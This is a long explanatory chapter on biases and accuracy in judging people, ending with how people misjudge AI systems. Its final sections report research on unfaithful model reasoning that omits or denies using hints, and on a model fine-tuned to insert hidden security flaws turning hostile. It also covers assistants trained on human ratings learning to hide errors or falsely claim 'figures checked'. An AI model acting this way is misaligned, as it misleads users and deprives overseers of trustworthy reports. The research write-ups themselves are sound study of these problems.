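Intelligence doesn't seem to remove the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who did better on measures of thinking ability had slightly larger blind spots. Their performance on tests of the biases generally didn't explain this, as it might have if they really were less biased. Mandel and colleagues tested ability themselves, whereas West's group had relied on scores that students reported, and found a similar correlation of 0.20 in both of their experiments. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found no such link. The correlation is too small to show that intelligence makes the blind spot much worse.

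Feeling objective doesn't seem to protect people from bias. In a 2005 experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, participants considered a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was "streetwise" and the other had more formal education. Whichever of these the man had, participants thought it mattered more for the job. According to Pronin, they were unaware of this, and those who believed they had been most objective showed the most bias.

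Each answer in this experiment was reasonable on its own, since a good police chief could need either quality. The bias appears only when we compare the two groups. A participant who examined her own thoughts would have found a sensible opinion about police work, with no sign that she would have held the opposite opinion if the candidates had swapped backgrounds. In another of the experiments, people who committed to criteria before they learned each applicant's sex did not discriminate, so the shifting criteria were probably part of the cause.

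Feeling objective may make people more biased because they check themselves less, or people may feel objective because they have found a good justification for a biased choice. In 2007, Uhlmann and Cohen led some participants to think of themselves as objective before they judged job applicants. These participants discriminated more against women, particularly if they held stereotyped beliefs. Confidence in one's objectivity can therefore increase bias, probably because it makes people act more readily on whatever thoughts they have.

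### How seeing bias makes conflict worse

People treat opponents differently once they think them biased. Pronin reports that American students favoured bombing terrorists after an experimenter led them to see the terrorists as biased and irrational, but favoured negotiation after being led to see them as objective and rational. Both preferences were sensible given what the students believed, since there is little point in negotiating with someone who can't reason. But people often think their opponents are biased and irrational merely because they disagree with them.

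Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin described the resulting spiral in 2008. In their studies, people thought those who disagreed with them were biased, and the more bias they saw, the more aggressively they wanted to respond. People whom the researchers led to see an opponent as biased also responded more aggressively. The targets of such responses then saw their opponents as more biased and less worth cooperating with. If the manager treats her deputy's objection as favouritism and overrules him, he may conclude that she has a grudge against the colleague, and his next objection will sound more partisan to her.

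Suspicion also affects how people judge offers of compromise. APS reports an experiment in which Ross showed Israelis peace proposals with false labels. The Israelis preferred a Palestinian proposal labelled as Israeli to an Israeli proposal labelled as Palestinian. The source of an offer can be a reasonable clue to its value, because opponents may have seen an advantage in it that the reader missed. But if people like their own side's proposal less when they think it comes from their opponents, they are unlikely to judge a real concession from those opponents fairly.

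Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) proposed that opponents in political debates often have more in common than they recognise. But asking people to imagine how the other side sees things can backfire. In another study that Pronin describes, participants in a dispute over limited resources had to consider their opponents' point of view. They concluded that their opponents would be selfish, and then behaved more selfishly themselves.

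## How accurate are these theories, and what improves them?

Most of the experiments so far put people in situations where the researchers expected them to go wrong. They show how a manager could misjudge her staff, but not how often she does so in an ordinary week. Finding that out requires comparing her judgements with what her staff are really like, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to do this.

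### Scoring a judgement of a person

Early researchers usually asked a judge to predict how other people would describe themselves, then counted the errors. Lee Cronbach showed in 1955 that such a score mixes several kinds of knowledge. If a manager rates all her staff on the same list of traits, her ratings can be right or wrong in four ways:

| Component | What the manager gets right |
|---|---|
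| Elevation | Her average rating, over all employees and traits |
| Differential elevation | Which employees score higher overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which traits are generally higher than others |
| Differential accuracy | Which employee is unusually high or low on which trait |

"Stereotype" here means a picture of the typical person and has nothing to do with ethnic or other groups. Such a picture can make someone seem perceptive about a man she has never met. Suppose the true scores out of ten are:

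| | Honesty | Politeness | Punctuality | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average employee | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| The manager's colleague | 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

If a stranger describes the average employee, her description can correlate at 0.64 with a particular employee's actual profile, even if it misses the lateness that most distinguishes him. Researchers therefore often separate normative accuracy, which is knowing what people in general are like, from distinctive accuracy, which is knowing how one person differs from them. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* does this by removing the average person's profile before comparing the ratings with the truth.

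Controlling for stereotype accuracy can change a study's conclusion. Sara Snodgrass found that subordinates were better at judging how their bosses saw them, while bosses were better at judging how subordinates saw themselves. Kenny et al. showed that stereotype accuracy could produce this pattern. After controlling for it, they found that subordinates were generally more accurate than their bosses.

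Every accuracy score also needs a standard of truth, and there is no definitive record of how careful a man is. In his textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, Funder rejects the view that accuracy is therefore meaningless. He recommends gathering all the information that bears on a judgement and accepting that some doubt will remain. For the colleague, this could include his description of himself, the opinions of people who know him and a count of his mistakes. The manager's judgement is more credible if it agrees with all of these than if it agrees only with the colleague's opinion of himself.

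### Biased and accurate at once

People often speak as if bias and accuracy were opposites. Tessa West and David Kenny's truth and bias model, published in 2011, treats them as separate influences on the same judgement. In a simplified form:

judgement = average truth + d + t × (truth − average truth) + b × (bias variable − its average) + random error

The directional bias, d, is how far the judgements are too high or too low on average. The weight t shows how strongly they follow the truth, and b shows how strongly they follow something else, such as the judge's own opinion or her liking for the person.

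Suppose a manager guesses the number of mistakes in each of four reports. On average, the reports actually contain five mistakes and are two days late. She guesses two mistakes too many overall (d = 2), gives the real differences between reports half their proper weight (t = 0.5), and adds a mistake for each extra day of lateness (b = 1).

| Report | Mistakes | Days late | Her guess |
|---|---|---|---|
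| A | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 9 |

Her guesses are never too low, and she can't tell a late report with few mistakes from a punctual one with many. But her guesses still correlate at 0.71 with the truth, so she is both biased and fairly accurate. If her staff produced only reports like A and D, using lateness would help her. She would correctly guess that the two reports differ by four mistakes, whereas without lateness she would guess two.

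People can view their romantic partners a little too favourably and still know a good deal about them. Garth Fletcher and Patrick Kerr combined studies of romantic relationships in 2010 and found an average correlation of 0.47 between people's judgements and the standards researchers used to check them. The judgements were also slightly too favourable on average.

### Strangers, friends and partners

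In 1988 David Funder and Randall Colvin compared how well friends and strangers could describe someone's personality. Strangers who had watched about five minutes of video of the person agreed with the person's self-ratings better than chance, and friends agreed considerably better than strangers. But in 1991 Colvin and Funder found that friends were no better than strangers at predicting how someone would behave in a situation much like the one in the video. Knowing someone helps mainly when people have to generalise beyond what a stranger could see.

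Agreement among strangers can be a misleading sign of accuracy. When Melinda Blackman and Funder showed viewers more video of the same person in 1998, the viewers' ratings of that person came closer to the person's own but hardly closer to one another's. The viewers had agreed from the start, probably in part because they shared assumptions about people who looked or spoke that way.

People also predict someone's opinions more accurately when they know that person better. In one of the 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), people predicted how someone else would respond to 21 statements about tastes and opinions. Without special instructions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with a romantic partner's answers and 0.07 with a stranger's.

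William Ickes studied the harder task of working out what someone is thinking during a conversation. In his method, a person watches a recording of a conversation he has just had and writes down what he was thinking and feeling at certain points. Someone else watches the recording, which stops at the same points, and guesses what he wrote. Raters give each guess 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content or 2 for essentially the same content, and researchers convert the total to a percentage of the maximum. With ten thoughts the maximum is 20 points, so a score of 20 per cent, or 4 points, could mean two perfect guesses or four that were roughly right.

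Ickes called this ability empathic accuracy. In *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, a 2011 interview for Meet Innovators, he gave typical scores of about 5 per cent for a baseline, 20 for strangers and 30 for close friends, and said married couples were comparable to best friends. But in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged 20 per cent for their partners' thoughts, the same as Ickes's figure for strangers. Scores from different conversations and different raters are hard to compare, and people may leave embarrassing thoughts out of their written accounts even when the other person guessed them correctly.

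In *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast tested how accurately people inferred someone's thoughts and feelings from a full video, the sound alone, a transcript or a silent video. Words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice. Visual cues contributed least, but they still helped.

There may be no general talent for reading other people's thoughts and feelings. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) reports that few traits reliably predict who will score well. In one study, people's scores on Ickes's method were unrelated to their scores on a method that tracks how positive or negative someone feels. People also read those they find attractive more accurately, and may do worse when a partner's thoughts threaten the relationship. A manager who guesses her husband's thoughts well may therefore not be as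 good at guessing her staff's.

### What a correct trait judgement requires

Funder's realistic accuracy model, published in 1995, explains how people can get traits right. Four things have to happen before a manager correctly concludes that her colleague is careful:

1. He does something relevant, such as checking his figures against the source.
2. He does it where she can see it.
3. She notices.
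4. She interprets it correctly, instead of deciding that he is slow.

If any step fails, the judge cannot reach an accurate judgement this way, so even a perceptive manager may misjudge people in an office where everybody works alone. In an invented example where each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Funder also expected accuracy to depend on the judge, the person judged, the trait and the information.

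If the model is right, different failures need different remedies. If the colleague checks his figures at home, where the manager can't see him, training her to be less biased will do nothing, but asking to see his working notes might help. More notes won't help if she has seen them and considers them fussy.

### Has social psychology collected too many errors?

Joachim Krueger and Funder argued in 2004 that social psychologists had focused too much on errors. An experimenter typically chooses a standard of correct judgement, tests whether people depart from it and calls any reliable departure a bias. With enough participants, even a tiny departure becomes statistically significant. This design can reveal errors but can't show how well people do overall. It also encourages long lists of biases, some of them opposites. For instance, people are said to overestimate both how common their opinions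 are and how unusual their talents are.

Krueger and Funder also thought that some supposed errors were reasonable given what people knew, such as the students' treating their own choice as evidence about others. They wanted researchers to study accuracy as well as error, and to ask when a habit that fails in the laboratory works elsewhere.

Defenders of the older research replied that researchers can learn how judgement works by studying its errors, much as they learn about vision from illusions, and that studying errors doesn't require believing that people are usually wrong. Dennis Regan and Thomas Gilovich also rejected the charge of negativity, arguing that someone who learns how strongly situations affect behaviour should become more compassionate towards people who behave badly.

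Psychologists learned something about obedience from Milgram's experiment that no average accuracy score could have shown them. But an experiment in which everyone wrote an assigned essay can't show how often readers misjudge authors, because most authors choose what they write. Eyal and colleagues describe the same problem in research on remedies. If researchers study only issues on which two groups are known to disagree, anything that stops people assuming agreement will appear to increase their understanding, even if they are no better at telling when others agree with them.

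### Are stereotypes accurate?

Accuracy is most hotly disputed for beliefs about groups. Lee Jussim, Jarret Crawford and Rachel Rubinstein concluded in a 2015 review that many stereotypes are fairly accurate. For beliefs about sex and ethnic groups, the correlation between people's average belief and measured differences was usually above 0.5 and often above 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for the average effect in social psychology.

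The largest correlations come from averaging many people's beliefs, which cancels much of their random error, and correlations for individuals are lower. Beliefs can also correlate highly with the facts and still exaggerate them. In a study by Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood (2018), Americans estimated that 32 per cent of Democrats were lesbian, gay or bisexual, when about 6 per cent were, and that 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 per cent did. Even so, they were right about which party had more of each group.

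Some stereotypes do not even rank groups correctly. In 2005, Antonio Terracciano and his colleagues compared beliefs about national character with personality ratings in 49 cultures and found almost no relation. Critics replied that the ratings might be inaccurate. A punctual person in a very punctual country, for example, may rate himself as average because he compares himself with his neighbours. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally when self-ratings agree with a stereotype.

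Other standards have problems too. Arrest figures depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. School results may be accurate but still reflect unequal schools or, to a small extent, teachers' expectations. Showing that two groups differ also doesn't explain why they differ. Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian objected that stereotypes often include an explanation. Someone who says that boys are good at mathematics may mean that they are naturally good at it, and comparing average marks can't show that this is true.

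Even a correct belief about a group says little about one member. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation in some skill, and scores in both follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random member of the better group will outperform a random member of the other only 64 per cent of the time. Information about the person should soon count for more:

best estimate = reliability × the person's score + (1 − reliability) × the group's average

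Suppose two applicants each score 60 on a test with a reliability of 0.8, and their groups average 50 and 55. The estimates of their true scores are 58 and 59, so a five-point difference between the groups becomes a one-point difference between the applicants. An employer may have moral or legal reasons to ignore that difference, even if doing so makes the estimates less accurate.

Jussim argues that people mostly behave as this formula recommends. In research he cites, information about the person affected judgements much more than stereotypes did. But in a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers. Résumés with names common among White Americans received about 50 per cent more replies than equivalent résumés with names common among Black Americans. Even a small influence on each judgement can matter a great deal to someone who applies for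 a hundred jobs.

Using a stereotype less doesn't always make judgements more accurate. Eyal and colleagues give the example of beliefs about age, which appear to be among the most accurate stereotypes. A young person who stops using them may judge an old person less accurately, unless she replaces them with something better.

### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two instructions for reducing bias in 1984. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deterred murder and another suggesting that it didn't. Those told to be as objective and unbiased as possible still found the study on their own side more convincing, much like students who received no advice. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, and this removed most of the bias.

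In their other experiment, drawing people's attention to the opposite personality type made them choose more balanced questions for an interview like Snyder and Swann's. Telling people to be fair fails because they already think they are, whereas the more specific question gives them something to check. The manager, for instance, could ask how often a careful employee would make the mistake she has just found, which is the part of the likelihood ratio she tends to neglect.

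These experiments measured bias, so they don't show that anyone's conclusions became more accurate. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found some evidence of improved accuracy in 2009. People estimated the dates of historical events, assumed their estimates were wrong, thought of reasons why, and estimated again. The average of the two answers was more accurate than the first alone. The technique can also backfire. Lawrence Sanna and his colleagues found in 2002 that asking people for two reasons why an event might have turned out differently worked better than asking for ten. People who had to think of ten became more convinced that the event had been inevitable, apparently because ten reasons were so hard to find.

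In all of these studies the prompt came immediately before the judgement, so they give little reason to think that people would still be asking the question a month later without being prompted.

### Imagining another person's view or asking about it

Eyal and colleagues found that putting oneself in somebody else's place did not consistently make predictions more accurate. Across 24 experiments on tasks such as reading facial expressions, detecting lies and predicting a partner's tastes, it made accuracy slightly worse overall. People relied less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate. The approach is commonly recommended, and when the researchers described their tests to 336 people, 68 per cent expected it to improve accuracy.

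The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner, while others spent the time asking their partner about the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly correct predictions | Predictions they thought were correct |
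|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered half | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered half | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking the partner clearly made predictions more accurate, but only for the statements the couple had discussed, whose answers the predictors had just heard. The predictors hardly knew that asking had helped. Their average confidence stayed close to 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, whichever method they had used. Imagining the partner's day left people more overconfident than using a strategy of their own choice.

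The statements had little to do with one another, so one answer couldn't reveal much about the rest. Real opinions are often related, so the manager might learn more from a few questions. The manager may also get false answers. An employee who fears for his job may say that he doesn't mind working on Saturdays, and the experiments on choice showed that people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons.

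Newer research on bargaining is consistent with these results. In *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* (2025), players had to negotiate their way into a group. Those told to consider the others' perspectives made more generous offers, but in the first experiment they were no more likely to be included and earned no more. The players who succeed through perspective-taking may have some other skill that instructions don't teach.

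Attempts to improve empathic accuracy have generally failed, but Hodges and colleagues consider feedback a possible exception. In a 1995 study by Carol Marangoni and others, people who were told what a speaker had actually been thinking during part of a recording were better at guessing her later thoughts. *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* reports a similar benefit for beliefs about other groups. Feedback about one speaker may still be of little use in guessing the thoughts of another.

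### Bias training

In 2015 Carey Morewedge and his colleagues tested whether a single session of training could reduce several biases, including the bias blind spot, correspondence bias and social projection. Some people watched a 30-minute video that explained the biases. Others played a computer game in which they made biased judgements, received personal feedback and practised again. The game reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two or three months later. The video reduced it by at least 19 per cent both times.

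Few remedies have such good evidence that they last. But the tests resembled the training, so people may have just learned to recognise a kind of question. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether the training helped in a different setting. Business students who had played the game were less likely to choose a poor, belief-confirming answer to a case about whether to enter a car race, although nobody had linked the case to the training. In 2021 Johan Korteling and colleagues reviewed the field and found about a dozen suitable studies of whether training lasts or transfers, only one of which tested transfer to a different setting. It is too early to assume that a trained manager will write fairer appraisals.

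### Structured interviews

A structured interview changes the procedure but does little to change the interviewer. She asks every applicant the same questions about the job, rates each answer on a written scale and combines the ratings by a fixed rule. This stops her asking loaded questions and makes one good answer less likely to raise her ratings of the others.

In 2022, Paul Sackett and his colleagues re-analysed the research on hiring. Structured interviews had an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones, so they accounted for about 18 and 4 per cent of the variation in performance respectively. Results varied widely between studies, and "performance" usually meant a supervisor's rating, which has its own biases. Even so, an improvement of this size in predicting performance months ahead is better evidence of accuracy than there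 is for most remedies.

A free conversation can make people more confident in their judgement of someone while making that judgement worse. In experiments that Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson published in 2013, students interviewed other students and predicted their grades. Their predictions were less accurate than when they had only the person's earlier grades. Some interviewees secretly answered questions at random, but the interviewers didn't notice and felt they had learned about as much as usual.

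### Keeping irrelevant information out

A fingerprint examiner may hear that the suspect has confessed. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched about five years earlier. The researchers told them that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly identified a man. Only one expert still called the prints a match. Three said they didn't match, and one couldn't decide.

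Five experts is a very small sample, and the story was unusually suggestive. In 2007 José Kerstholt and her colleagues found no effect of expectations on shoeprint examiners. But in 2019 Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko reviewed 29 studies from several forensic fields, and most of the studies of case information found that it influenced examiners.

Using the confession might even make the examiner right more often, since people who confess are usually guilty. But the court will hear about the confession too. Suppose the confession has a likelihood ratio of 10 and the prints alone have a ratio of 20. If the two are independent, together they should multiply the odds of guilt by 200. If the examiner lets the confession influence her and reports a ratio of 200 for the prints, the court will count the confession again and multiply the odds by 2,000.

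Dror and others therefore recommend a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and records what she sees before she looks at the suspect's. She receives other information only if she needs it for the comparison, and in a fixed order. If she changes her mind after seeing the suspect's print, the record shows what she changed and when. As long as the laboratory follows the procedure, the protection doesn't depend on the examiner noticing her own bias.

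## What theories do people apply to AI systems?

Suppose an AI system now drafts some of the department's reports, so the manager has to predict its behaviour as well as her staff's. The system is a large language model. Its developers first trained it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing, then trained it to act as a helpful assistant. The manager can't see how it works, so she is likely to rely on what she knows about people. For example, if it leaves out a table, she may decide it is careless.

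Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that isn't human, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did with moving shapes. In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and seems to fit, when they want to understand or predict the thing they are dealing with, and when they lack company.

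A chatbot meets the first condition better than most machines because it replies in fluent sentences and calls itself "I". The second applies whenever its answers surprise someone who depends on them. The third depends on the user. According to *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, people draw partly on their own experience and partly on what they know of others, so anthropomorphism can include social projection onto a machine. For example, a user who feels embarrassed when she apologises may assume that a chatbot feels embarrassed when it does.

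### How much mind do people attribute to chatbots?

In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two thirds chose a rating above the lowest point on the scale. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that people who were more familiar with AI attributed more capacity for experience to it.

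The two thirds of Americans in this result include anyone who chose 5 on a scale of 100, so it doesn't show that they all think ChatGPT is conscious. In 2023 Jacy Reese Anthis and his colleagues found that about one in five American adults thought some existing AI system was sentient. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2024 was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among researchers. For 2034 the figures were 30 and 25 per cent. Most people therefore seem to think that AI systems could be conscious without believing that they are.

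Even these answers may overstate or understate what people think. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can call a chatbot conscious without believing it. People can also imply that a chatbot is conscious, for example by saying that it cares about them.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people's impressions of a chatbot's consciousness depended more on whether its text contained emotion or reflections on its own thinking than on how much it appeared to know. The same cue made some people more inclined to attribute consciousness and others less.

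Believing that a system has feelings is also different from trusting it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a 410-person experiment in which people who thought a language model was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more subjective experience to it took its advice somewhat less often. So a manager who is sure her system feels nothing could still trust it too much if she judges its abilities as she would judge a person's.

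### From a hard task to an easier one

People usually learn skills in a similar order. Someone who can do calculus has almost certainly learned arithmetic, so an employer who sees her solve a calculus problem can reasonably trust her with the office accounts. A language model doesn't learn from text in that order, and its abilities can have gaps where a person's wouldn't.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from a model's answers. They use the term "human generalization function" for the way people change their beliefs about whether a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly trusts the first model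 only with arithmetic, but wrongly assumes that the second can do all mathematics. If she gives the second model equal numbers of questions of all three kinds, it will get a third of them wrong and so do worse than the first, even though it is more capable.

To measure such beliefs, the researchers asked people online how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and then asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and the survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would, and its predictions suggest that a wrong answer changes people's beliefs more often than a right one (46 against 32 per cent of the time).

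The researchers then used BERT's predictions to score eight models on how well people would anticipate their performance:

score for one question = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the probability of success that people would expect. The number α is larger when mistakes cost more. For a user who would rely on a model only if she was at least 99 per cent sure, α is 99, so doubt about a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as confidence in a right one. After averaging and rescaling, a perfect score is 1. Four of the models scored:

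| Model | User who needs 50% confidence | User who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

The other four were Mistral Instruct, StripedHyena Nous and two smaller versions of Llama-2. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence. In their example, Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered a question about saving and consumption, and people then expected it to get a basic sum right, but it got the sum wrong.

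The reversal is very small, however. With α at 99, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. It was 38 or 39 per cent for all eight models, so people would have been roughly 60 per cent confident that each model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. This is better evidence that people can't tell where a model will fail than that they do worse with a more capable one.

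All eight models are now old, and later ones answer about 90 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, so there are fewer failures for people to miss on that test. But newer models have had large gaps in ability too. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two months later, Alek Safar published a test in which models had to read the time from pictures of clock faces. The best of 11 models, the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 per cent right, while people got 89 per cent. Developers can close a gap once they know about it, so the manager should test a new model on the tasks she needs it to do, including easy ones.

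### From a long explanation to knowledge

A manager can usually take an employee's long explanation of an answer as a sign that the employee knows something about it, because inventing a detailed and plausible explanation is hard. A language model can produce such an explanation as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. If it always produces one, the explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, and it should not change the manager's opinion of the answer.

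*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. Across the main experiments, 301 people saw questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see.

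They measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence ratings would give 0.5.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People who read its usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about their mistakes, but little of it reached readers. People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people would probably overestimate the models' accuracy less in ordinary use.

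In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, as they should. In cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

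All three models are now old. The newest, GPT-4o mini, produced about the same gap as the others, though on a different kind of question. If a newer model is right more often, readers who trust every answer will make fewer mistakes, but they may be no better at spotting wrong answers.

### From stated reasons to real ones

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people naturally read this as a record of how the model reached its answer. People's own explanations are often unreliable, as the studies with stockings and swapped photographs showed. But in a study by Morris and colleagues, people's reports of how they had chosen between homes matched their choices well.

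In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match the calculations they traced inside it. One set of calculations estimated the total, while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had evidently learned to explain sums from human writing, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people learn plausible reasons from their culture.

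Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested written reasoning more broadly that year. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so an accurate account of the model's reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it didn't mention the hint.

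Another 2025 study, by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13 per cent of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had done badly on the test with hints, did it in only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned before answering.

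The difference may depend on whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach its answer. It can follow a professor's opinion, for example, without writing anything down. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with Claude and Qwen models and made some hints hard to decode. When the models had to work through a hint in writing to use it, their reasoning nearly always showed that they had used it.

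Newer models still have this problem. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5, was fairly informative about their behaviour, and generally more so when it was longer. But in 2026, William Walden found that reasoning models would deny having used a hint even when he asked them directly. If the manager's system writes out a long calculation, it probably used that calculation, but when it gives three reasons for preferring one supplier, the deciding reason may not be among them.

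### When human concepts work

Human concepts may still be useful for understanding AI systems, despite these failures. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument for applying them. Someone can usually predict how ChatGPT will respond by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant with beliefs and goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that explaining people by their beliefs and desires works so well because they really have them. If the same method works for a language model, perhaps the model has something similar.

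Another explanation is that the model produces a character's behaviour. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of chatbots as playing roles. In 2026 Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic developed a related idea, the persona selection model. On this view, a model learns from human text to imitate a huge range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. We should then be able to predict the assistant's behaviour from human psychology, whether or not the model has beliefs of its own, because people wrote the text it learned from.

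This view makes different predictions from one that treats a model as a collection of separate habits. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant put security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a chosen set of unrelated questions. Learning only a habit of writing bad code should not have changed those answers, but a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too. When the users in the examples asked for equally flawed code for a class on computer security, so that the assistant no longer seemed malicious, the model hardly ever gave such answers.

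The character view also differs from treating the model as a person. A person acting in a play still has a character of her own that her friends can rely on, but a model may have nothing so stable. In 2026 Christina Lu and her colleagues found that several models tended to drift away from the assistant character during emotional or philosophical conversations.

Knowing the character also doesn't show what the system can do or how it does it. The manager might correctly expect her assistant to reply politely, apologise for errors and describe addition as a schoolteacher would, but still know little about whether it can read a clock or how it added the numbers.

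### Learning from an evaluator who may be wrong

The manager's theory of the system can also change the system, if its developers train it on her ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. But people can only rate what they think the system did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour because they approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

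*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators see only part of what a system does. In one example, an assistant installing software can hide error messages. If the user takes the absence of visible errors as a good sign, the assistant learns in training to hide them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a system trained on such evaluations that falls short of the best behaviour will make its work look better than it is, put effort into impressing the evaluator at the expense of the task, or both.

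A possible remedy is to work out what the evaluator believed when she gave her rating. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each behaviour by its features, meaning the aspects of it that the evaluator cares about. They assume that she gives each feature a fixed weight, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't:

true value = sum, over all features, of (amount present × weight)

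feedback = sum, over all features, of (amount she believes is present × weight)

The weights are the same in both formulas, but the amounts may differ. A human belief model specifies the features, how much of each every possible behaviour contains, and how much of each the evaluator believes is present in what she sees. It can also include any known limits on her weights. With this model and her feedback, the developers can try to solve for the weights and then calculate the true value of each behaviour.

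Suppose that the manager's system ends a report with the words "figures checked". It may have checked them, or it may have invented the claim, and the two reports look exactly alike. She gives real checking a weight of 4 and an invented check −6, but the developers don't know this. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the system checked the figures, so she rates the report:

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1

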